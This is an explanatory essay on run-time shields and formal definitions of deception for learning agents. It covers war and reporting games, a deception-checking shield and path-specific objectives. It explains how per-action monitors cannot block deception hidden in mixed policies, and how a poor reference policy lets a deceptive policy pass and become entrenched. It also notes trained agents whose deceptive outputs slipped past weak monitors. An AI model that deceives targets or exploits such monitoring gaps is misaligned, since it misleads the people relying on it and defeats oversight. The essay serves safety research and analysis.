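A safe shield is saturated if allowing any additional policy would make it unsafe. For s₁ and s₂, one such shield allows the risky action with probability up to p in s₁ and up to 1 − p in s₂. On the graph, this is a rectangle whose corner touches the sloping side of the triangle. Every p from 0 to 1 gives a different saturated shield, and each allows policies that the others block. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one, so someone has to decide which acceptable policies to give up.

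Saturated shields always exist, but the general proof gives no method for finding one. Heck and colleagues move toward one by starting with the classical shield and adding permissions as they go through a record of the agent's choices. They permit a choice after the history that led to it if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the requirement. The resulting shield depends on the order of the record. If a run through s₁ comes first, the shield permits the risky action there and can never permit it in s₂.

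The offline version builds the shield from a log before use. The online version starts without a log and updates after each episode, so it blocks every new risky choice at least once, even if the choice is acceptable. Updating in the middle of an episode would avoid this delay but lose the guarantee. If the shield started as the classical shield, it would find during a run through s₁ that permitting the risky action in s₁ is safe, and during a run through s₂ it would find the same for s₂. It would therefore allow an agent that is risky in both states to take the risky action on every run.

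### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested these shields in a small corridor with a pit, two drone delivery grids, and a power management task in which a system serves requests until its battery runs out. The models ranged from 15 to about 87,000 states. In each model, they tried a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent and a random agent, each with three thresholds. Each cell below gives the probability of reaching the bad state, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

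| Shield | Power management, greedy agent, threshold 0.01 | Larger drone grid, greedy agent, threshold 0.2 | Smaller drone grid, random agent, threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.479 | 0.912 | 0.962 |
| Classical | 0.000, 77% | 0.000, 16% | 0.000, 72% |
| Additive delta | 0.479, 100% | 0.139, 92% | 0.052, 84% |
| Optimistic | 0.165, 100% | 0.586, 97% | 0.269, 100% |
| Pessimistic | 0.000, 77% | 0.000, 16% | 0.000, 72% |
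| Online | 0.010, 79% | 0.197, 73% | 0.000, 72% |
| Offline | 0.010, 79% | 0.200, 74% | 0.000, 72% |
| Offline, without memory | 0.009, 79% | 0.000, 16% | 0.027, 81% |

In power management, the additive delta-shield allowed every choice the greedy agent made, so the risk stayed at 0.479, the same as without a shield. The online shield kept the risk at 0.010 and still allowed slightly more choices than the classical shield. In the corridor, the delta-shield was too restrictive. With the greedy agent and a threshold of 0.1, it allowed only 2% of choices, the same as the classical shield, while the online shield allowed 20% and kept the risk at 0.100.

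The optimistic shield allowed every choice in power management, so it cannot have changed the agent's behaviour or lowered its risk from 0.479 to 0.165. The two figures probably differ because they measure different things. The optimistic and online shields' figures come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, while 0.479 is a computed probability with no step limit. The online shield's 0.010 also leaves out what happens after step 50, but the proof of safety covers those later steps, and the computed risk for the offline shield is also 0.010.

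The new shields were not always the most permissive. In the larger drone grid, the additive delta-shield allowed more choices than the online and offline shields and stayed under the threshold, though it was not guaranteed to. With the random agent in the smaller grid, the online and offline shields were no more permissive than the classical one after a million steps, because a random agent seldom repeats a long history exactly and permission after one history does not carry over to another. The shield without memory, which uses only the current state, did better in that test but gained nothing in the larger grid.

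The online shield was slower than the classical shield, but not enough to be a serious obstacle. It handled 700 to 1,800 choices per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical shield, and needed less than 500 megabytes of extra memory. All of these shields require an exact model of the environment.

### What a run-time monitor can enforce

Computer security researchers had already met a similar limit. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program run and stops it before it breaks a rule. Firewalls and most protections built into operating systems work this way. His answer rests on three restrictions:

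- The monitor judges each run by itself, so the rule must have the form "every run satisfies condition P".
- The monitor cannot use the future. A program may stop at any moment, so if the run so far violates P, the monitor must step in even if later steps would have put things right.
- The monitor must reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

Only safety requirements, in the technical sense used for the water tank, satisfy all three. Access control is a safety requirement because a run breaks the rule at the moment someone attempts a forbidden operation. A ban on leaking secrets is not, because whether a program leaks depends on what it would do in other possible runs. Suppose a program prints 7 when the secret number is 7. If it prints 7 whatever the secret is, it leaks nothing, and if it always prints the secret, it leaks everything, but this run is the same in both cases.

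Schneider sees no material difference between replacing a forbidden step and stopping the program, so his argument also applies to shields that substitute a safe action. Monitors that can hold back or insert actions can enforce a somewhat wider range of requirements, but they also check only one run at a time. In practice, to prevent leaks, designers use a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce, such as forbidding a program to send messages after it has read a file. This rule also blocks harmless messages, much as the pessimistic shield blocks acceptable risks.

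### Requirements on sets of runs

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) named and formalized these wider requirements. An ordinary requirement, which they call a trace property, is a set of acceptable runs, and a system meets it if all the system's runs belong to that set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs, and a system meets it if the complete set of the system's runs is one of those sets.

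A requirement that the mean response time in each run be below one second is a trace property, because each run can be checked on its own. If the requirement instead applies to the mean over all runs, it is a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if the others are fast enough. A limit on the probability of a bad state is also a hyperproperty, because one bad run is acceptable if bad runs are rare enough.

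Blocking behaviour can break a hyperproperty, although it can never break a trace property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that nondeterministically outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the rule that its possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If a shield blocked the two harmless options of simply outputting 0 or 1, the system would always output the secret, so the shield would cause a leak.

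The linear temporal logic used for the water tank describes one run at a time, so it cannot express many of these requirements. Micinski, Rabe, Sánchez and several co-authors (2014) extended it to HyperLTL, which can refer to several runs at once. For example, a designer can require that any two runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs. They also built a prototype program that checks systems against requirements written in part of HyperLTL.

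### What a whole-policy check needs

A checker that can read the whole policy avoids the impossibility theorem, which applies only to functions of a history and a proposed choice. For s₁ and s₂, the checker reads x and y from the policy, computes 0.5x + 0.5y and accepts the policy if the result is at most 0.5. It therefore accepts exactly the policies in the triangle. For larger problems, it combines the policy with a model of the environment, so that only chance determines what happens, and computes the probability of reaching the bad state. Heck and colleagues used this kind of calculation to score most of their shields. Similarly, Schneider excluded compilers and theorem-provers from his class of monitors because they analyse a program's text to learn about all its possible runs.

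Checking the whole policy has drawbacks that a per-action shield avoids. The policy must be in a form that the checker can analyze, and any change to it requires a new check. The checker must also finish before the agent acts. If the checker can only accept or reject a policy, the agent needs another policy to fall back on, whereas a per-action shield can correct one bad choice and leave the rest of the policy alone.

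If nobody can read the policy, a tester may still be able to sample it by running it many times. Clarkson and Schneider model this with an observer who can restart the system at will and collect finitely many partial runs. The observer learns some of what the system can do, but can never rule out other behavior. No finite collection of runs can prove whether a requirement on an average or a high probability is met, because further runs could always change the average, so sampling gives statistical confidence instead. If 300 independent runs all avoid the bad state, a tester can be about 95% confident that the probability of reaching it is below 1%. The same confidence for a limit of 0.01% would take about 30,000 such runs.

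Some hyperproperties are easier to refute. If public outputs must not depend on a secret, two runs that differ only in the secret and produce different public outputs are enough to show a violation. Clarkson and Schneider show how to check such rules by treating two copies of the system as one larger system, which turns the rule into an ordinary safety requirement. A tester with a copy of the flight-booking assistant can likewise run one conversation twice, once with a successful booking and once with a failed one, and compare what it tells the customer.

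## When a policy counts as deceptive

A program needs an exact definition of deception to check a policy for it, but many researchers work without one. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) cite their earlier review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, which found that 39% gave no formal definition.

Sahbane and colleagues take theirs from philosophy, where to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. In their version for games, a signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if three conditions hold:

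1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

A program cannot look up an agent's beliefs or intentions, so the definition uses tests of behaviour. These tests compare what the agent does with what it would do if the game were changed in a precisely specified way.

### The war game as a graph

In the main example, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows its own type, but T does not. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this move before deciding whether to attack. S earns 2 if T does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. T earns 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong S alone, and 0 otherwise.

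A structural causal game represents such a situation as a graph. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, developed the framework by combining game theory with the causal models that statisticians use. The graph has three kinds of variable:

- chance variables, such as S's type
- decision variables, such as the moves of S and T
- utility variables, which record what each agent earns

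An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent sees the variable before deciding. In the war game, arrows run from S's type to S's move and from S's move to T's move. No arrow runs from S's type to T's move, because T never sees the type.

The game also contains a rule for every variable except the decisions, which follow the agents' policies. All the randomness is in background variables, whose values make up the setting. The setting and the policies together determine every other variable. If S and T do not randomise, the war game has only two settings, one in which S is strong and one in which it is weak.

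Separating chance from the rules makes it possible to answer counterfactual questions, such as what T would have done in the same setting if it had seen S's type. To answer one, a program holds the setting constant, changes one part of the graph and recomputes the rest. A causal model without background variables can predict the average effect of a change, but not what would have happened in a particular run.

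In a game, the effect of a change also depends on whether the agents know about it. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and who decides whether to go to university. University lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2, a job raises either's by 5, and the firm sees only the worker's education. In one equilibrium, the firm hires only graduates. A lottery then sends half of all workers to university, regardless of character. If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, it keeps its old rule and workers receive an average payoff of 1.75. If it does know, it realises that it can't infer character from education, so its best policy is to offer everyone a job, and the average payoff is 4.25.

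The tests of belief and intention let one agent adapt to the change while the other's policy stays the same.

### Testing for belief

An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false.

Suppose that S defends whether it is strong or weak, and that T attacks only when S retreats. When S is weak, it defends and T holds back. T would also have held back if it had seen that S was strong, but would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. By this test, T falsely believes that S is strong.

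The second half of the test excludes agents whose behavior doesn't depend on S's type. A target that never attacked anyone would also behave as though S were strong. But learning that S was weak would not change its behavior, so it has no belief about S's type.

The same test gives a less obvious result for S. A weak S has seen that it is weak, but it would have defended whatever it had seen, so the test finds that it has no belief about its type at all. This is enough for the third condition, which requires only that S does not believe the false proposition. If the definition had required S to believe that the proposition is false, the policy of always defending would have escaped it. (In their worked example, Sahbane and colleagues write at this point that S does not believe it is weak. The definition requires that S does not believe it is strong. By the behavioural test, both are true.)

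### Testing for intention

An agent intends an outcome if wanting that outcome explains why it chose its policy over an alternative. To test this, suppose the outcome were certain to happen under either policy. If the alternative would then be just as good for the agent, it chose its policy to bring the outcome about.

The natural alternative in the war game is the honest policy, under which S defends when strong and retreats when weak. As long as T attacks only on retreat, a strong S that defends earns 3. A weak S earns 1 if it retreats, because T attacks it, and 2 if it defends. The averages are

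honest: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8
always defend: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9

S therefore does better by always defending. T has no reason to change its policy either, since holding back against a defending S is right nine times out of ten. The two policies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. The equilibrium depends on S rarely being weak, because if S were weak more than half the time, T would do better to attack an S that always defended.

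Now suppose T is certain not to attack. A weak S can retreat safely and earn 3, so the honest policy averages 3, while always defending still averages 2.9. S would switch to the honest policy, which means it was defending to prevent an attack. S therefore intentionally causes T's decision, and all three conditions hold when S is weak.

The table gives S's average earnings for all four policies that do not involve randomising.

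| S's policy | T attacks only on retreat | T never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defend when strong, retreat when weak (honest) | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Always retreat | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Retreat when strong, defend when weak (reversed) | 0.2 | 2.0 |

### Two formal versions of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formalises this test, as do Hammond and colleagues. Both build on earlier work by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Hammond and colleagues define the intention behind a single decision, whereas Ward and colleagues define the intention behind a whole policy.

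In the version by Hammond and colleagues, an agent intends an outcome by making a decision d if three conditions hold. First, some other decision would be at least as good if a certain set of variables, including the outcome, kept the values they have under d, and no smaller set would be enough. Second, the outcome is possible under d. Third, no other outcome possible under d would be better for the agent.

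Applied literally to the war game, this version misses the deception because it compares defending in every setting with retreating in every setting. Even if T is certain not to attack, always retreating earns only 2.1, less than the 2.9 from always defending, so preventing an attack does not by itself explain the choice. The comparison leaves out the honest policy because that policy is not a single decision. Considering only the case where S has already seen that it is weak fixes this. Defending then earns 2, while retreating earns 1 if T attacks and 3 if T is certain not to, so S again counts as intending to prevent an attack.

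Ward and colleagues compare the agent's policy π with an alternative policy π̂. Write Y for a set of variables and W for the settings in which they are held fixed. The agent intends the outcomes of Y in those settings if

average utility of π ≤ average utility of π̂ when Y keeps its values under π in the settings W

and no smaller choice of Y or W would satisfy the inequality. In the war game, it is enough to fix T's move in the weak setting. A weak S can then retreat without being attacked, and the honest policy earns 3 in both settings. Fixing T's move in the strong setting changes nothing, because T does not attack a strong S that follows the honest policy. S therefore intends to prevent an attack only when it is weak, which is also the only time T is mistaken.

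If the alternative is already at least as good as π, the inequality holds with nothing fixed. The smallest choice is then to fix nothing, so π intends nothing relative to that alternative. A policy that misleads T but earns S less than an honest policy is therefore not deceptive relative to that honest policy. For example, if T attacks when S retreats, always retreating makes T attack a strong S by mistake but earns S only 0.1.

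Ward and colleagues also drop the condition that the intended outcome be the best one possible, because it gives the wrong answer in some cases. Their example is an algorithm that recommends videos and earns reward while the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the most reward, though the algorithm cannot cause it. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch only in cases where the user falls asleep, whereas under the newer definition it does so only in cases where its choice of video affects whether the user watches. They also prove that an agent cannot intend an outcome that none of its policies could change. For an agent to intend an outcome, the graph must contain a path from the agent's decision through that outcome to the agent's utility. S can intend T's move because S's move influences T's move,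 which in turn influences what S earns.

### Whether a per-action shield would be enough

The deceptive act in the war game is a single move, but none of these papers considers whether a per-action shield could prevent it. The argument below is new and combines the definition with the mixing lemma of Heck and colleagues: a shield that allows several policies must also allow any policy that always looks like one of them.

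If T's policy never changes, a per-action shield is enough. When T always attacks if S retreats and never otherwise, the shield can forbid S to defend when it is weak. S can then either follow the honest policy, which does not mislead T, or always retreat, which misleads T only to S's disadvantage. The shield also blocks the reversed policy, which would earn S only 0.2. It needs access to S's type but not to the rest of S's policy.

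The experiments of Sahbane and colleagues fall under this case because they keep T's policy fixed throughout. A per-action rule would have been enough, but someone would have had to work out which move to forbid. The deception check instead finds the deceptive policy from the payoffs and the definition of deception.

The answer changes if T learns how S behaves and chooses its best reply.

| S's policy | T's best reply | When T is wrong | S's average |
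|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Attack if S retreats | Never | 2.8 |
| Reversed | Attack if S defends | Never | 1.8 |
| Always defend | Do not attack | When S is weak | 2.9 |
| Always retreat | Do not attack | When S is weak | 2.1 |

The honest and reversed policies are now two codes for the same information. Under the reversed code, retreating means that S is strong, and a target that knows the code reads it correctly every time. Neither policy can be deceptive, because T never has a false belief. Always defending is still deceptive relative to the honest code, since S would again prefer the honest code if T were certain not to attack. (Always retreating misleads T too, but it pays S less than the honest code, so relative to that code it is not intentional.)

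Always defending is also a mixture of the two codes, because S follows the honest code when it is strong and the reversed code when it is weak. Suppose a shield sees a weak S about to defend. If S is using the reversed code, T can correctly infer from this move that S is weak. If S always defends, the same move deceives T. The shield cannot tell these cases apart because it cannot see what S would have done if it had been strong. By the mixing lemma, any per-action shield that allows both codes must also allow S to always defend, so it cannot block the deception. The lemma depends only on what the shield can see before S moves, so it still applies when T's reply depends on S's whole policy.

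The same thing can happen with the flight-booking assistant. One assistant writes to customers only when a booking has failed, and another only when a booking has succeeded. Customers who know their assistant's habits can interpret its silence correctly. A third assistant never writes at all. It behaves like the first assistant after a successful booking and like the second after a failed one. If four bookings in five succeed, its customers will reasonably take silence to mean success, and one in five will be wrong. A shield that judges each action separately cannot block silence after a failed booking without also blocking the second assistant, which misleads nobody.

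A designer can avoid the problem by choosing one code and enforcing it. Forbidding S to defend when weak allows the honest code but rules out the reversed one. In the war game S loses little from this, since the honest code gives it a higher reward anyway. Ordinary language also fixes the meaning of many statements, so a rule against claiming success after an error works whatever else the assistant does. Enforcing a code is harder where the meaning depends on the speaker's habits, as it does with silence, emphasis and the choice of which facts to mention. A whole-policy check can allow both codes, because it covers what S does in each setting and can therefore account for how T will interpret S's actions.

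### Objections to the definition

The definition bases belief and intention on behaviour alone, although many philosophers regard them as states of mind. *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (Park et al., 2023) answers a similar worry by appealing to functionalism, the view that a system has beliefs and goals if it has sufficiently complex capabilities of the right kind. This reply helps little with the war game, where S's policy consists of two entries in a table. A better reply is that the shield's purpose does not depend on whether S has a mind. Either way, T makes a mistake, and S chose its policy because it benefits from that mistake.

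Ward and colleagues give a more technical defence. They define a purely behavioural version of intention, under which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy once the outcome is certain. They prove that this agrees with their main definition if the agent finds the best policy after any change to the game and departs from the alternative only for a strictly higher reward.

The behavioural test has been applied to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to collect a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still headed for the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. Another agent had trained with coins in many places and changed course when the coin moved, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

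Real systems meet the two conditions only approximately, so the test can give strange results. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Its behaviour changed once the outcome was certain, so a naive application of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, in which case the test is wrong. Alternatively, the name may have made the model give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful, in which case the test may be right. Under either explanation, the added sentence did more than make the outcome certain. The war game avoids this problem because the program has the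 complete game and can fix T's move without changing anything else.

Another objection is that intention depends on which alternative the test uses. Always defending counts as intended to prevent an attack if the alternative is the honest policy, but not if the alternative is always retreating, because always retreating would earn only 2.1 even if T were certain not to attack. Always defending is therefore deceptive relative to one alternative but not the other, even though its effect on T is the same.

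Ward and colleagues reduce this dependence by comparing a policy with a set of alternatives and requiring only that one of them reveal the intention. If the set includes the honest policy, the test detects the deception. But the mathematics does not determine which policies S could reasonably have followed, so someone still has to decide. Sahbane and colleagues compare each candidate with a single reference policy, so their check depends heavily on the choice of reference.

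The definition also excludes misleading behaviour that is not intentional. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would have started the fire even if the car had been certain to be destroyed anyway. Lawyers distinguish such indirect intent from direct intent, and the definition covers only direct intent. An agent therefore does not deceive T if it foresees that T will be misled but gains nothing from it.

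Some researchers therefore prefer a wider definition. Park and colleagues count an AI system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth, and they do not require it to have the goal of producing false beliefs. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, leave out intention altogether, because they want to avoid assumptions about what goes on inside a model. They call a signal deceptive if it meets three conditions:

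- The receiver's action benefits the signaller, or could do so.
- The action is a rational response to what the receiver believes.
- The receiver's belief conflicts with the signaller's, even if it happens to be true.

Dropping the first condition of the original definition would make it too broad. Suppose S has no way to send a signal. T does best by never attacking, and one time in ten it wrongly spares a weak S. By the behavioural test, T then has a false belief that S does not share, but S has done nothing to cause it. Requiring the signaller to cause the receiver's belief and benefit from the response excludes this case without referring to intention.

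The definitions disagree in a slightly modified version of the war game. Suppose S earns the extra point for defending whatever its type, and T still attacks only if S retreats. Always defending now earns S 3, and the honest policy earns 2.7. Even if T were certain not to attack, the honest policy would earn only 2.9, so S would still always defend. Under the simple test that Sahbane and colleagues use, S therefore does not intend to prevent an attack and does not deceive T. But T still wrongly spares a weak S, and S benefits from the mistake as much as before. Under the definition of Chen and colleagues, the signal is deceptive if S's knowledge that it is weak counts as a belief.

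The version by Ward and colleagues allows an agent to have reasons that are sufficient only together, as when someone gives to charity partly to help and partly for the tax deduction. Its result here depends on how the designer draws the graph. If a single variable records everything S earns, fixing that variable alone satisfies the inequality, so T's move does not count as intended. If the point for defending has its own variable, the honest policy does as well only when both that point and T's move are fixed, so T's move counts as intended and S counts as deceptive. A designer who wants the check to flag such cases should therefore give each source of reward its own variable.

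## The shield that rejects deceptive policies

Sahbane and colleagues turn their definition of deception into two procedures. The deception check tests whether S deceives T under a given policy. The training loop runs this check on candidate policies, and the learner can adopt only those that pass. They compare this shield with an older method that changes the reward S trains on, without inspecting the policy.

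### The deception check

The check needs a complete model of the game, the policies of S and T, a reference policy for S, and a proposition φ that T might wrongly believe. It goes through the settings one at a time. In each setting, it

1. plays the game with the two policies, which determines every variable
2. tests whether S intends to cause T's decision, using the reference policy as the alternative
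3. tests whether S believes φ and whether T believes φ
4. looks up whether φ is true
5. reports deception and stops if S intends T's decision, T believes φ, S does not believe φ, and φ is false.

A policy passes if the check gets through every setting without finding deception.

In the war game, let φ be "S is strong". The candidate policy is to always defend, and the reference is the honest policy. In the strong setting, φ is true, so there is no deception. In the weak setting, the earlier calculation showed that all the conditions for deception hold, so the check rejects the candidate.

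The check rejects a policy even if it rarely deceives. S is weak in one game out of ten, but the result would be the same if S were weak in one game out of a million. Probabilities affect the result only through the average earnings used in the test of intention.

Sahbane and colleagues call the check sound and complete, meaning it flags every policy that is deceptive by their definition and no others. The claim is correct, but it covers only the game, target's policy, reference and proposition the designer supplied.

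### The training loop

The loop starts with a reference policy that the designer already knows to be safe. For each setting in turn, the program in the published listing then samples an action from the current policy, calculates "the optimal policy", checks that policy against the current one as the reference, and adopts it if it passes.

As written, S learns very little from this loop. T's policy never changes, so always defending remains the optimal policy in the war game. If S starts with the honest policy, the check rejects the same candidate every time and S keeps the honest policy. This is a good outcome, but it depends on the designer's choice of starting policy. Also, no later line in the listing uses the sampled action.

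The accompanying text describes a different procedure. S plays several games "with random settings and policy", and as soon as it finds a safe policy that performs better than the reference, that policy becomes the new reference. The listing doesn't require a candidate to beat the reference. The version in the text can improve on a poor start, because it also tries policies that are good but not optimal.

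The two would be consistent if "the optimal policy" means the policy that looks best in the games played so far. That policy would vary early on. After ten games there is a 35% chance that S has never been weak, in which case the honest policy and always defending look equally good. With more experience, always defending consistently looks best, and from then on a shield with an honest reference rejects every proposal. S keeps the last policy that passed, which may not be the best honest one.

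The shield checks a candidate policy after the learner draws it at random but before the learner decides whether to keep it, so the check tests whether misleading T would be the reason for keeping the policy. The draw alone doesn't show that S intends to deceive. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates this with a system that tosses two coins, one to decide whether it trades on inside information and one to decide whether it admits to doing so. A quarter of the time it trades and conceals the trade, yet nothing in the system chose concealment for its effect on anyone. The same is true of a random candidate when it is first drawn, but the learner would then keep it because it earns more. In the war game, always defending earns more only because T makes a mistake.

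### Path-specific objectives

The rival method removes the incentive to deceive. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed it in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* for parts of an environment they call delicate, meaning hard to write a reward for and easy for an agent to damage on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example. The designer trains a recommendation system so that it gains nothing by changing those beliefs, and so doesn't have to decide which ones the system should encourage.

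An action can affect the reward along several paths in the causal graph. A path-specific objective counts only the effects that travel along permitted paths. Let Z stand for the delicate variables, a for the action under evaluation and ā for a default action. The agent trains on

U(a, Z(ā)),

the reward that a would bring if Z had the values it would have had under ā. The agent therefore gets no credit for anything it achieves by changing Z.

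The designer has to supply the values of Z(ā), which Farquhar and colleagues call "natural". The most principled of the three sources they suggest is a simulation of what would happen under a trustworthy policy. If that isn't possible, the designer can use a rule for how Z usually develops or freeze Z at its current value. Whatever the source, the values must not depend on the agent's action, or the agent will again have a motive to influence Z.

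Their simplest example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. A path-specific agent whose training freezes the person's position gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long way and earns 1. If the person falls into the river by accident, the same agent takes the short way, because it still reacts to the person's position even though it has no incentive to change it.

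For deception, the delicate variable is T's decision. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) introduced the war game in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* and already planned to use path-specific objectives to work towards a solution. Sahbane and colleagues test a version that deletes the arrow from S's move to T's move, fills in T's move from a natural distribution, and trains S in the altered game.

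Once the arrow is gone, no path runs from S's move through T's decision to S's reward. Ward and colleagues proved that S can intend T's decision only if such a path exists, so S cannot intend it in the game it trains on.

In the war game, suppose that T attacks with probability q during training, whatever S does. S earns an average of 2(1 − q) from the times T does not attack, which it cannot change, plus 1 whenever it makes the move that suits its type. The honest policy always makes that move, always defending makes it 90% of the time, always retreating makes it 10% of the time, and the reversed policy never makes it. The honest policy is therefore best for every value of q, so the choice of natural distribution makes no difference. In the real game, where T can once again see S's move, the honest policy earns 2.8.

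Farquhar and colleagues stress that their method removes an agent's incentive to influence a delicate variable, but the agent may still affect it. They tested the method in a simulated recommendation system where users grow more interested in the topics they are shown. Over 100 runs, path-specific training slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but tastes still drifted, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The method is safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that an agent with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to do harm.

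T's decision isn't always stable in this sense. In the modified war game, S earns the extra point for defending, whatever its type. Under path-specific training, S learns to always defend for the sake of the point, and T still wrongly spares a weak S. The deception shield also allows this policy when it guarantees only T's move. Both methods use the same idea of intention, so neither prevents S from misleading T as a side effect.

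### The reporting game

Cutting the arrow also removes S's ability to help T. Sahbane and colleagues point out that a path-specific agent will not teach, persuade or coordinate with anyone, because it gains nothing by influencing them. They built their second game to show this drawback.

In this game, X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and Y is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. S sees both and reports a number. T sees only the report and bets on the value of X. S earns some reward when T bets correctly, but when Y is 1 it can earn more if T bets on the number after X, with 0 following 2.

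Sahbane and colleagues give no exact payoffs for this game. For illustration, let S earn 1 when T bets correctly, 2 when Y is 1 and T bets on the next number up, and 0 otherwise. If T always follows the report, the averages are

truthful: 1.0
misreport when Y = 1: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1

T should follow the report in both cases, because even a misreporting S tells the truth nine times in ten, while a blind guess is right one time in three.

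With the arrow from report to bet deleted, S earns the same whatever it reports. If T guesses evenly during training, S earns an average of 0.9 × ⅓ + 0.1 × (⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 2) = 0.4. Filling in T's bets from an honest baseline would not help, because S would then earn 1.0 for every report. Either way, training gives S no reason to prefer a true report to a false one, so it ends with an arbitrary policy.

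The shield leaves the arrow in place. If T were guaranteed to bet as it does under the misreporting policy, S would earn 1.1 whatever it reported, so S's only reason to misreport is the effect on T. T also holds a false belief about X that S does not share. The check therefore rejects the misreporting policy and accepts the truthful one, under which T is never wrong.

The result depends on checking enough propositions, because each check covers only one. Suppose the designer checks only "X is 1". S can report 2 when X and Y are both 1 and tell the truth otherwise. T then wrongly believes that X is 2, but the check detects only false beliefs that X is 1, so the policy passes and earns about 1.03. To prevent this, the designer has to run the check for all three values of X. One proposition was enough in the war game only because S gains from just one kind of mistake there.

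Checking all three values makes the shield very strict here. S has three possible reports for each of six combinations of X and Y, which gives 3⁶ = 729 deterministic policies. S earns only through T's bets, so any candidate that beats the reference counts as intending those bets. Such a candidate passes only if T is never wrong, and only the truthful policy among the 729 achieves this. The shield would even reject a policy that misleads T much less often than the reference does. A learner that draws policies at random would need 729 draws on average to find the truthful one.

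### What the experiments showed

Sahbane and colleagues describe their results in words and give no reward figures. The averages in brackets come from the illustrative payoffs given above for the reporting game.

| Training method | War game | Reporting game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceptive, optimal (2.9) | Deceptive, optimal (1.1) |
| Path-specific objective | Not deceptive, best honest policy (2.8) | Not deceptive, sub-optimal (0.4 for a typical arbitrary policy) |
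| Shield | Not deceptive, best honest policy (2.8) | Not deceptive, best honest policy (1.0) |

They conclude in their abstract that shielding "tends to achieve higher reward". This rests on the reporting game alone, since shielding and path-specific objectives tie in the war game. In the reporting game, S can earn reward only by influencing T, so a method that forbids all influence has to fail. The comparison does show that a shield can permit honest influence, which a path-specific objective cannot. The size of this advantage in other games depends on how much of S's reward comes from honest influence.

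A policy that is not deceptive can also be unhelpful to T, as the path-specific agent shows. This S has learned nothing and always reports 0. It has no motive to mislead, but a T that follows its reports is wrong two times out of three. With the deceptive S, which usually tells the truth, T is wrong one time in ten.

We can learn little from the results about learning under a shield. Sahbane and colleagues do not state which reference policy each experiment started from, how many candidates the learner tried, or how many times they repeated the training. If the reference was already the best honest policy, the shield could reach the reported result by rejecting every candidate. They describe the work as a proof of concept and acknowledge that both games last only one step, that the optimal policies are easy to find without training, and that nobody knows whether the loop converges to good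 safe policies in general.

Keeping T's policy fixed is easier to justify. Sahbane and colleagues chose games in which S seldom gains by deceiving, so T does best to keep trusting the signal. *ℵ-IPOMDP (2024)*, which tries to protect the target instead of restricting the signaller, measures how much a victim loses through such trust. It defines the victim's regret as the difference between what the victim earns and what an agent that could reason about the deception would earn in its place. This regret is zero in both games, because a target that knew S's exact policy would still spare an S that always defends and would still bet on a report that is right 90% of the time. A cleverer target would therefore gain nothing, so any protection has to act on S.

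### How a poor reference lets deception through

The shield requires a safe policy to start from, and there may be several. In the war game, a cautious designer might start with the policy of always retreating, which never leads T to think that a weak S is strong. The calculations below use the payoffs and test from the paper by Sahbane and colleagues but do not appear in it.

Suppose the first candidate policy is to always defend, and the reference policy is to always retreat. The candidate earns 2.9 and the reference earns 0.1. Even if T were certain not to attack, the reference would earn only 2.1, so under the test the candidate does not intend to prevent an attack. The candidate therefore passes, and the learner adopts it because it earns more than the reference.

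This mistake is permanent because no policy in the game earns more than 2.9, so no later candidate can beat the new reference. The honest policy would pass the check, but the learner rejects it because it earns only 2.8. The deceptive policy is now the shield's standard of safe behaviour. Li and colleagues observed something similar when they trained agents under weaker monitors. Once a single deceptive output got past the monitor, training reinforced it until it dominated the agent's behaviour.

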